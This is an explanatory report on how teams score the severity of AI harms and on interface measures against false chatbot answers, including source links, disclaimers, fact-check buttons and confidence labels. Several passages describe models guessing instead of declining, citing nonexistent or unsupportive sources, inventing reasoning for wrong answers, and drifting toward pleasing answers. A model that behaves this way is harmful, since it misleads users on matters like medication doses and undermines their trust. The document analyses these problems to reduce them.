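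In the study, "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the risk may have been on people's minds for other reasons, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Different groups also answered the two questions, since only those with relevant expertise rated the risk's severity. A risk's low severity rank for the whole world doesn't determine how much it matters in a particular product. The experts judged health care, for example, to be highly vulnerable to overreliance.

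### Multiplying the scores

Once a team has its scores, it needs some way to combine them. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step and scores every possible failure. It then multiplies three scores, usually from 1 to 10, to get a risk priority number:

*Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection*

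A high occurrence score means the failure happens often, and a high detection score means people are unlikely to notice it in time. The team deals with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the health assistant sometimes gives a wrong drug dose and often gives outdated clinic hours. The scores here are illustrative, and the words beside them come from a scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applied the method to exam fairness.

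| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose | 9 (serious) | 2 (remote) | 7 (slight chance of detection) | 126 |
| Outdated opening hours | 2 (very slight) | 8 (high) | 8 (very slight chance of detection) | 128 |

A team that set its priorities by these numbers would correct the opening hours in the clinic listings before it addressed a fault that could kill someone.

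Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the arithmetic goes wrong because the scores are ordinal, which means that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two such scores has no clear meaning. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some, such as 72, can come from 24 different combinations of scores.

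A small disagreement between raters can also change the total a lot, because raising one score by a point adds the product of the other two. Rating the severity of the opening hours 3 instead of 2 adds 64 to the total, while rating the severity of the wrong dose 10 instead of 9 adds only 14.

The gaps in severity between harms seem to grow much larger as the harms get worse. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content on Facebook. To avoid a fixed scale, they asked participants how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. In every country, severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst. If people judge harm from AI products in the same way,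 a ten-point scale greatly understates how much worse the most severe harms are than the rest.

The method also depends on the team thinking of the right failures. Shebl and colleagues followed two English hospital teams that analyzed the use of two antibiotics, and compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had missed the types of failure involved in nine of the incidents, and seven of these were omitted doses. The teams also scored severity much higher than the incident reports did. Shebl and colleagues think the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, whereas the people filing reports had seen what happened to the patient. It is reasonable to rate either the worst outcome or the actual one, but a team should choose which before it starts scoring.

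Hospitals still use the number. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, calculates it but acknowledges that the scores are ordinal judgments by experts, not measurements of risk.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA also multiplies scores, combining a hazard's likelihood, severity and "observability" into a total from 1 to 64. Severity is the sum of two scores, one for how long the hazard lasts and one for how suddenly it begins. The formula doesn't account for how many people are hurt or how badly. The document's sample analysis gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the permitted scores can produce.

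The three separate scores can still help a designer, even if multiplying them gives a misleading result. A source link under the dose makes an error easier to notice, so it should improve the detection score. Withholding doses altogether lowers the occurrence score. Neither measure changes how bad it is to take the wrong dose, so the severity score stays at 9.

### Floors and ranks

The simplest fix is a severity floor, a rule that any fault scored at or above a set severity gets attention whatever its other scores. With a floor of 8, the wrong dose goes to the top of the list, ahead of the opening hours. The rule is crude because the team still has to choose the threshold, and someone who wants to avoid extra work can score a fault at 7. But it stops a deadly fault from ranking low just because it is rare, and it fits the UN principle of starting with the most severe harms.

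NVIDIA does something similar in its first round of review, according to Simkin and colleagues. Each model gets a level from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three sets the overall level. Health care counts as a 3, so a medical product gets at least a 3, even if it is simple or closely supervised. Ordinary safeguards don't lower the level either, though technical limits on where people can use the model may. A level 5 product needs approval from an independent committee. Another way to avoid multiplication is a grid that gives a result for each pair of levels, like the one medical-device regulators use for software.

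*AI Harmonics* tries to avoid numerical severity. The method starts with a collection of incidents and ranks the affected groups by severity. In the demonstration, artists and content creators rank lowest of nine groups, users sixth, vulnerable groups seventh and the general public ninth, the highest. For each category of harm, the researchers calculate each group's share of the cases. They then draw a curve that adds up these shares from the lowest-ranked group to the highest, with the curve's height showing each group's rank. The area under the curve is the category's score, between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that more of the harm fell on higher-ranked groups.

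The researchers applied this method to 816 annotations from the AIAAIC Repository. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51. To test the method, they swapped neighbouring groups in the order up to five times, and the ranking of the categories hardly changed.

The claim to avoid numerical assumptions doesn't quite hold up. With *M* groups, the area under the curve works out as:

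*Score = (average rank of the affected groups − ½) ÷ M*

If half of the cases affect users and half affect the general public, the average rank is 7.5 and the score is 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78. Averaging the ranks assumes that the step from artists to the next group is as large as the step from vulnerable groups to government, although the method was meant to remove assumptions of this kind.

The score also depends heavily on the order of the groups. Swapping neighbouring groups makes little difference, but when the researchers tried the most extreme orders, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The ranks describe who was hurt, not how badly. A user who dies and a user who loses an afternoon count equally, and both count for less than a mild nuisance to the general public. The method may help a regulator see which groups bear a type of harm, but it wouldn't show the health assistant's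 builders that they should fix the dose first, as a severity floor would.

### Who does the rating

All of these methods need someone to judge how bad a harm is, and people from different groups sometimes disagree. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and had them rate the harmfulness of 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images on a five-point scale. The probability that a woman's rating of harm to herself was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters, and 0.503, almost no difference, for the youngest and oldest. The gaps narrowed when people rated how harmful others would find the image.

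These differences are small on average, and individuals disagreed much more than groups did. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Raters would probably agree more on everyday images, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters.

Small differences between groups of raters can still change whether an image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, a realistic size for a safety review, and looked for images that one group's panels would usually flag and everyone else's would usually pass. Among the 450 images that concerned bias, they found 24 to 28 such images for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful, though they did better on sexual and violent ones.

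Groups also differ in how they judge other harms. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) found that women were more concerned than men about many harms that could follow when educational services use data about someone's personality or emotional state. Men weren't more concerned in any comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that the countries in their survey differed significantly over which content was worst, though severity rose in the same exponential way in each.

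When a few colleagues score severity in a meeting, the result depends partly on who they are. More raters would even out individual quirks, but if they all come from the same background, they may still underrate harms that mostly fall on other people. Averaging the ratings of a mixed panel can hide a minority's strong objection, so it seems sensible to look at the ratings of the people most exposed to a harm separately before combining them with everyone else's.

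### Slow harms and harms to dignity

Like the incident databases, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* misses harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. An earlier version had only one incident with more than negligible environmental damage. That count is a poor measure of AI's environmental cost because electricity use isn't recorded as an incident.

In NVIDIA's formula, a permanent hazard scores 4 for severity if it begins instantly but only 2.5 if it builds up gradually. This makes some sense because a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But someone has to be watching for it, and a user who slowly stops checking the assistant's answers may never notice the change. A team can partly correct for this by rating the effect of a year of use on a person, as well as the effect of a single answer.

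Harms to dignity are also difficult to judge because an outsider often can't confirm them. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who watches a violent video. Someone else can see the video and the child's tears, but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child didn't cry. They note that reasonable people often disagree about whether such a harm has happened, let alone how severe it was.

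The scale in the Delphi study has no column for psychological harm, and several of its other columns rate severity by how many people are affected. A violation of rights, for example, reaches "minor" when it involves significant restrictions "affecting thousands". If the health assistant humiliated one patient about her weight, a rater would probably have to call the harm negligible. The UN test handles this case better because it separates how serious a harm is for each person from how many people it affects.

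## Published schemes that pair harm categories with interface measures

A severity score helps a team decide which harm to deal with first, but not what to put on the screen. Several companies and public bodies have published advice on interface measures. Microsoft's guide for designers is the most direct, because it lists measures for each of its six categories of harm. The guide is part of Fluent 2, the shared design rules and components for Microsoft products.

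### Microsoft's measures for each category

Microsoft gives one list per category, and most users will never see some of the work on it. Separated into two columns, the lists look like this:

| Category | Interface measures | Testing, review and other work |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | A standard disclaimer, relevant sources, and friction that prompts users to check before acting | None |
| Incomplete | Notices that an answer is partial or that the system has limits | A clear definition of the AI's task |
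| Biased | A way to flag biased output | Review of content for inclusiveness, and tests with different groups of users |
| Inappropriate or unsafe | A report option for "Unsafe or problematic content" | Safeguards in the model, and a route from user reports to safety reviewers |
| Non-transparent | Labels on AI content, sources beside the text, the disclaimer, and a description of the AI's scope wherever users can start it | None |
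| Overreliance | Caveats beside the answer, source links, friction before use, and no design that makes the answer look authoritative | None |

The disclaimer reads "AI-generated content may be incorrect. Check for accuracy." For biased and unsafe output, the only interface measure is a way for users to complain after they have read the answer. Refusals are not on any of the lists, though the model's safeguards presumably include them.

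The lists for inaccurate output and overreliance both include a caveat, sources and friction, and the overreliance list adds only advice against authoritative-looking designs. A team could merge the two categories with little change to the interface, but keeping them separate may remind the team to ask whether users check the answers as well as whether the answers are right.

The scheme has no category for privacy leakage. The nearest is non-transparency, which includes unclear or missing consent language about data use. If the health assistant told a user plainly that it would record that she was pregnant, and then told her employer, none of the six categories would fit. Elsewhere, Microsoft's *Responsible AI for agent design* names privacy violations as a harm, alongside bias and misinformation. An agent is an AI system that can take actions for the user, such as booking an appointment.

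### How a design with 93% can fail

Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a companion page in Fluent 2, explains how reviewers score a finished design. Its nine criteria cover error handling, tone, overreliance, user control, feedback, what the product discloses beforehand, whether it sets realistic expectations, whether users can tell where AI is in use, and whether they can check its reasoning.

Reviewers score each criterion from 0 to 3. A 0 means critical components are missing, a 1 means the design needs improvement, a 2 means it "Satisfies MVP" (is good enough for a minimum viable product), and a 3 means it is ideal. On overreliance, for example, a design gets a 0 if it has no disclaimer and a 1 if the disclaimer appears in only some places. It gets a 2 if most outputs carry the disclaimer and users can check sources and accuracy. A 3 requires the approved disclaimer on every output and direct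 links to the relevant part of each source.

The reviewers then add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total. They leave out any criterion that doesn't apply to the product. With all nine, the maximum is 27 points, and the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Percentage | Points out of 27 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% or more | 25 to 27 | Ready to ship |
| B | 80% to 90% | 22 to 24 | Conditionally ready |
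| C | 75% to 80% | 21 | Needs improvement before shipping |
| Fail | Below 75% | 20 or fewer | Must change and return for another review |

A design fails regardless of its percentage if it has two or more 0s, or a 0 or 1 on overreliance. An agent also fails if it has a 0 or 1 on setting expectations, which means that users don't learn when it is active and how much it can do by itself.

Suppose the health assistant gets eight scores of 3 and a 1 on overreliance because some screens lack the disclaimer. Its total is 25 out of 27, or 93%, which is an A by percentage. The product still fails because the rule works like a severity floor for overreliance. If the 1 had been for error messages instead, the product could ship.

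Privacy has no such protection. It appears only within other criteria, as consent wording, notices about an agent's memory, and settings. A health agent that didn't make clear what it remembered and had hard-to-find privacy settings might lose one point for each fault. It would then have 25 points and pass with an A.

The scoring rules have other oddities. A product that scores 2 on all nine criteria is good enough on each, but its total is 18 out of 27, or 67%, and it fails. The conditions for a B are inconsistent, because they require at least 2 on every criterion and also a plan for improving any 0s. None of the criteria is specifically about expectations for agents, but several mention agents, so reviewers have to decide which score triggers the automatic fail.

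### NIST's tags and Google's errors

NIST, the US standards agency, names 12 risks of generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile. They include data privacy and hallucination, which is listed as "confabulation". Another risk, "human-AI configuration", covers overreliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it and unjustified aversion to it.

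A team can't simply look up a risk and read off the measures. NIST groups its suggested actions by the parts of a broader framework for managing AI risk, and tags each action with the risks it addresses. These are some of the actions closest to the interface:

| Suggested action | Risk tags | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consider telling users that the product uses generative AI | Human-AI configuration | Interface |
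| Define which kinds of queries the application should refuse | Human-AI configuration | Policy that sets an interface measure |
| Set policies for user feedback, with instructions and any means of recourse | Human-AI configuration | Policy that sets an interface measure |
| Filter out harmful, false or illegal content | Information integrity, bias, dangerous content, obscene content | Filter around the model |
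| Check the sources and citations in outputs, before release and afterwards | Confabulation | Testing |
| Detect personal information in outputs | Data privacy | Testing or filtering |

The tags can mislead readers. Someone who searched for "dangerous content" would miss the advice on which queries to refuse, because NIST tags it only as human-AI configuration. For false information, Microsoft shows the user a source and leaves it to the user to check, while NIST has the organization check the citations, and the two approaches would work well together. NIST probably has few interface measures because the working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, testing before release, the origin of content, and the disclosure of incidents.

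According to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST is revising the broader framework, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. That instruction concerns the framework, but the profile's entries on information integrity, bias and environmental impact cover similar subjects, so a team that borrows them should keep its own copy.

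Google's advice starts from errors instead of harms. The chapter *Errors + Graceful Failure* in the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), by Google's PAIR research team, matches sources of error with responses. For instance, if a system has too little data for a confident answer, it should explain why and suggest another way forward. If mislabelled training data caused the error, users should be able to correct the label.

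Google PAIR also asks designers to consider the stakes, which Microsoft's lists mostly omit. Decisions about health, safety and money have high stakes. An error is more likely to cause trouble if the user is a novice or distracted, or if only a narrow range of answers is acceptable. A pregnant woman's question about a dose meets several of these conditions, but Microsoft prescribes the same disclaimer for it as for a question about film trivia.

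The two companies also differ on how much a product should explain when something goes wrong. Microsoft wants error messages to name what failed, explain why and offer two ways forward. Google PAIR warns that too much explanation helps people who want to abuse the product. If an email app explained why it had failed to catch each spam message, spammers would learn how to get past the filter. The health assistant's refusal may reach a worried patient or someone planning a poisoning, and wording that helps the patient may also help the poisoner.

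This chapter seems to belong to an older edition of the guidebook, which Google last revised in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The *People-centered AI* session at Google's 2024 developer conference offered advice on generative AI from a "recently updated" version. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces five newer principles, such as treating safety as "an evolving endeavor". The principles call for safeguards for different levels of risk, but don't specify which safeguard suits which error.

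### Interfaces that cause harm

These schemes treat the interface mainly as a remedy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked at how it can do damage. They searched a database of computing research for work published between 2000 and February 2024 that combined terms for AI systems with terms such as "dark pattern" and "manipulative design". Of 295 records, 17 met their criteria. They added ten from other sources, which made 27 articles, and found four themes:

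- Dark patterns steer people into choices that are bad for them. One study found that ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chats out of training had to give up their chat history or find a request form hidden in a help page. None of the participants managed to find it.
- Anthropomorphism, or making a system seem human, can lead users to trust it too much and tell it sensitive things.
- Explanations can make a system seem more capable whatever they contain, and designers can word them too confidently or bury them in menus.
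- Seamless design, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, removes the pauses in which people might think.

Microsoft's advice already reflects some of this research. Microsoft counts phrases like "I feel" against a product and recommends friction to interrupt seamless design. It also recommends panels that show how the AI reached its answer, which fits less well with the research on explanations. If any explanation makes a system look more capable, such panels could increase overreliance. NIST has a similar concern about models that invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer.

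The review can't show how common these harms are, because Ibrahim and colleagues searched for harmful designs and deliberately left out the benefits. Twelve of the 27 articles concern recommendation systems, such as video feeds, and only seven concern conversational systems.

Ibrahim and colleagues then built a model, called DECAI, of how a user and an AI system influence each other over time. It borrows from control theory, the study of systems such as home heating. A thermostat decides how much heat a room needs, a heater supplies it, and a sensor measures the result. In DECAI, the AI takes the place of the thermostat and the user takes the place of the room. The interface is both the heater and the sensor, because it presents the AI's output and collects the user's response. In slightly simplified notation:

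*What the user sees = f(O, A(d₁))*

*What the system receives = g(I, A(d₂))*

*Next output = h(O, α × what the system receives)*

*O* is the AI's output, and *I* is the user's response. *A(d₁)* is the push from a display feature, such as a source link, and *A(d₂)* is the push from a feature that collects responses, such as a report button. *α* is how strongly the user's response affects the next output.

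A team using the model works through five questions: what condition the user is in (her expertise and emotional state, for example), which design features matter and what they push her to do, how this affects her, how the effect changes with repeated use, and how often the system updates.

Suppose the health assistant shows a thumbs-up button under every answer but hides the report form two menus down. The company hears from pleased users but rarely from harmed ones. If it adjusts the model to suit this feedback, the answers may become more pleasing without becoming safer, and users will press the button more often. Ibrahim and colleagues call this reinforcing feedback. Optimizing feedback, by contrast, moves the system closer to its goal, which in DECAI is to minimize harm to the user.

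The model covers one user and one system, so it leaves out third parties, who suffer most of the harm recorded in incident databases. Its account of change over time is also mostly conjecture, because only about a quarter of the 27 articles mentioned long-term effects, and only briefly.

### What users can report

A team can use a report form to check whether its harm categories match what happens to users. Microsoft recommends offering specific options over a vague request for feedback. Its sample menu has six: "Output wasn't factual", "Incomplete output", "No sources provided", "Unsafe or problematic content", "Questionable sources" and "Other". With these options, the team can sort reports by harm and send the dangerous ones to safety reviewers.

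The team can also use reports to revise the taxonomy. If many people choose "Other" and describe the assistant bringing up their pregnancy in an unrelated chat, the team probably needs a category for privacy. If reviewers keep moving reports from one category to another, users may not understand the difference between the two categories.

The menu has no option for bias, even though Microsoft relies on users to flag biased output and includes a bias option in its example for the top feedback score. The menu also omits overreliance, which is easier to justify because a user who has accepted a wrong answer doesn't know that she has anything to report. Google PAIR calls mistakes that neither the user nor the system notices "background errors", and advises teams to look for them with separate quality checks because feedback is unlikely to reveal them.

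Other organizations design the form differently. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, from a design system for web applications, describes a list of issues that opens after a thumbs-down. Each team writes its own list, so the options can fit the product closely, but a company can't easily compare reports across products. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), part of the state's AI policy, suggests a thumbs up or down and the question "what was wrong?", and has a human review the replies. An open question lets users report a harm that nobody predicted, but someone has to sort the answers.

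Few users will give useful feedback. Adobe's *Better AI requires better human collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "try again". At that rate, if the health assistant gave a wrong dose in 100 conversations, about four would contain any feedback. A prominent form might get more feedback, but Microsoft also wants the form to warn users that it sends the prompt and response to the company, and some people won't want to share a conversation about their health. The form also doesn't reach third parties, such as the infant whose parent received bad advice about tuberculosis screening.

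### The evidence behind the pairings

Microsoft cites no experiments for its six lists. The measures are plausible, but a designer can't learn from the guide whether a disclaimer makes people check a dose or whether they stop noticing it after a week. The review rubric has the same weakness because it mostly scores a design on whether it has the right components. A product could get a 3 on overreliance while its users accepted every wrong answer.

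Google PAIR says its guidebook draws on data and insights from more than a hundred Google employees, industry experts and academic research. This broader basis applies to the book as a whole, and the chapter on errors doesn't report a test of each response. NIST limited its profile to risks with some empirical evidence. That is evidence that the problems are real, but it doesn't show that the suggested actions solve them. NIST does recommend studies of how users understand AI content and how they may act on it.

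Some guidance doesn't prescribe a measure for each harm. Microsoft's *Types of harm* pairs harms with questions, such as how a technology could reduce appropriate human oversight. Google's *Safety guidance* has developers identify the risks of their own application, make adjustments and test until the results are good enough. This is more work for the team, but it allows for the possibility that a measure that suits one product won't suit another.

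Companies test their fixes, but often only by checking the output. Microsoft's *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* describes a group that scores a system's responses, then measures them again after other teams have made changes. Scoring responses can show that a filter removed demeaning text, but not whether a source link is effective, because that depends on what the reader does.

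To test the pairing for overreliance, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of the health assistant, scoring 1 and 3 on Microsoft's criterion, and plant the same errors in both. They would count how often people accepted wrong answers and how often people rejected right ones. They would need both counts because a disclaimer that made people distrust everything would reduce overreliance but could still leave patients worse off.

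## Citations and verification steps against false information

Microsoft recommends source links to counter inaccurate output, non-transparency and overreliance, so its scheme depends heavily on them. Several experiments have tested whether people use such links and whether the links stop them from accepting false answers.

### How citations work and where they fail

Many chatbots that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the web or a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and passes it to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The product then attaches the sources as numbers beside particular claims or as a list at the end. Finally, the reader opens a source and compares it with the claim. If a health assistant gives the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 100 mg twice a day, the link should lead to a page that gives the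 same starting dose for that drug.

A system can also write first and look for sources afterwards. Ding, Facciani and colleagues built a test site for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) where GPT-4 answered the question and the site then searched Google for pages that matched the answer. Such a page may well support the answer, but the model did not use it as a source, so the link can make a guess look like research. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and one took links as a sign that the AI "actually went in and did research".

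The same person had also followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist. Invented sources are the most notorious fault because lawyers like Schwartz have cited them in court, but software can catch many of them by testing whether each link opens.

A citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because the link works and the page covers the right subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which popular AI search engines frequently made statements their sources did not support. The cited page can also be wrong. *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post about how people look for information, adds that comparing a chatbot with a search engine helps less when both draw on overlapping material that has already passed through AI.

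An organization can look for invented and irrelevant sources itself, as NIST advises. It can't make the user open the link.

### How often models guess

Citations matter more when a model tends to answer questions it doesn't know the answer to. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm that compares AI models, measures this tendency with factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. The firm defines a "hallucination rate":

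*Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have responded "I don't know."

The rate varies widely among leading models. It is 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so OpenAI's figures aren't strictly comparable with Google's.

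A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so out of 100 questions the model must get about 12 wrong and leave about nine unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get right), although only about one in eight of its answers is wrong.

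A low rate can also mislead. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions. A team choosing a model for the health assistant should look at both the accuracy and the rate.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best net scores were barely above zero. But the test measures what models can recall. A product that looks things up will make different mistakes, such as misreading a page, and the user still has to notice them.

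### How many people check

In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time but not always, and only 39 people said they never did. The most common method was looking up more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot provided.

In experiments that recorded what people did, they checked much less in some settings than in others. In one of these experiments, reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave some users of a health chatbot a button that checked the answer for them.

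| Study | What counted as checking | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, online | Resting the mouse on a citation number to see the web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Opening a source link | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, on video calls | Checking a source while thinking aloud | 63.8% of answers with sources |
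| Liao and Sundar, online | Clicking an optional button | Nearly half of the people who had the option |

The lowest figure may be too high, because a mouse can rest on a citation number by accident, and people can see a web address without reading the page. The highest figure comes from 16 people who knew a researcher was watching. People alone at home with a worrying symptom might check more than paid participants with a trivia question, or they might be too frightened or tired to check at all.

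People also vary widely in ways that averages don't show. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 did so every time they could. Yazan (2026) found that the decision to verify depended mainly on how much people already trusted chatbots, and much less on the particular answer. Some people checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. If that holds for the health assistant, users who trust it by default will most need the link under a wrong dose but be the least likely to open it.

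### Why sources can raise trust and still reduce mistakes

Ding and colleagues had 303 participants each ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person's answers came with no citations, one or five. The cited pages matched the answer for some people and were random pages from earlier participants' questions for others. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, although people with five citations were more likely to check at least one (59 of 101) than people with one (24 of 96).

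Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, a citation adds 0.39 points and making it random subtracts 0.27, so a random citation is only about 0.13 points better than none. They also treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. However, *Just Checking* describes research by Li and Aral in which citations increased trust even when they were incorrect or made up.

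Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted answers the researchers knew to be wrong. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half of the replies included an explanation, and half included three links to real and mostly accurate pages. Participants were not supposed to search the web themselves.

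| What Theta's reply contained | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Even in the best of the four versions, about two-thirds of people accepted a wrong answer, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

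The two studies are compatible because sources can raise trust and reduce mistakes at the same time. Seeing a link reassures people, and some of those who read the source notice the error. Both effects appear in Kim and colleagues' data. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. But people who opened a source rejected the wrong answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources and didn't open them.

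This explanation is incomplete. People who saw no sources rejected wrong answers only 19.5% of the time, slightly less often than people who had links but ignored them. Perhaps seeing the web addresses was enough to help some people spot wrong answers. The people who opened links also chose to do so, and may have been more careful to begin with.

The balance between the two effects depends on the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could do harm by making a reply look more trustworthy. Such links would reassure users without helping them correct false information, but a team that measures only users' trust in the health assistant would count this as a success.

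### Whether to add an explanation

Most chatbots cite sources and explain their answers, but whether they should include the explanation depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people reached the correct answer slightly more often with sources alone (52.6%) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, an explanation would be worth adding for any model that was right more than about 57% of the time.

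That calculation treats rejecting a correct answer as just as bad as accepting a wrong one. Suppose the health assistant gives the right dose 95% of the time. Leaving out the explanation would then be better only if accepting a wrong dose was at least 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a drug that could damage a fetus. These numbers come from trivia questions, so a team would need to measure its own, but it could use the same method.

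An explanation can sometimes expose a wrong answer by contradicting itself, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One put Brazil's share of South Americans at more than two-thirds, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. People accepted these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions all came from three questions, though, and wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to spot for other reasons. Still, Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which would help users who don't read closely.

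### Fact-check buttons

A fact-check button does some of the checking for the user. Google's Gemini app has one called "Double-check response", which highlights doubtful claims in red and accurate ones in green. The user can click a claim to see the sources.

Liao and Sundar tested the general idea on 477 people who believed they were helping to try out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and got false information back. In one example, the assistant said that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was more conversational with some people than with others. It also came with one of four verification designs:

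- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- an optional button that checked whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which users had to click before they could continue

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an account from Penn State, that an icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. People who verified the answer were also less likely to accept the false claim. A more conversational style made the false information more credible. Yazan likewise found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot that was wrong.

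The required button shows the effect of checking more clearly than the optional one, because people who click an optional button may already have doubts. It is also more annoying, and if the health assistant required a click after every answer, users might soon click without reading the result. An experiment with a single question can't detect that. A team could instead require the check only for answers about doses or emergencies.

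Liao and Sundar gave every participant false information, so their experiment can't show whether a check also makes people doubt true answers. If it does, some patients will reject good advice. The check also has to be accurate, since a wrong dose highlighted in green would probably be more persuasive than one with no highlight.

Telling people to "check this online" is probably a weak safeguard against false information. In Yazan's study, people kept relying on the chatbot even though they could search the web. Those who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used traditional web search were not. This is a correlation, and a second AI can share the first one's mistakes.

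### Confidence labels

Factuality indicators are features that help users judge whether an answer is true. They include sources as well as labels that show how confident the system is. Warren and colleagues tested several on 5,151 American adults in the largest of these experiments. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with one of the following:

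- nothing extra
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons and a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect answers 3.63 on a five-point accuracy scale. The incorrect labetalol answer listed a starting dose five times the correct one and a daily maximum of 7,400 mg instead of 2,400 mg.

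High-confidence answers scored 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, so stated confidence affected scores about as much as correctness did. Warren and colleagues found no sign that this effect differed between right and wrong answers. A confidence label's usefulness therefore depends on its accuracy. A low-confidence label on a wrong dose makes people slightly more suspicious of it than a high-confidence label would.

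The type of indicator mattered very little. Participants trusted answers with source icons or simple labels slightly more than answers with percentages, but often no more than answers with no indicator. They saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing a source. That effect was smaller than Ding and colleagues' results might suggest.

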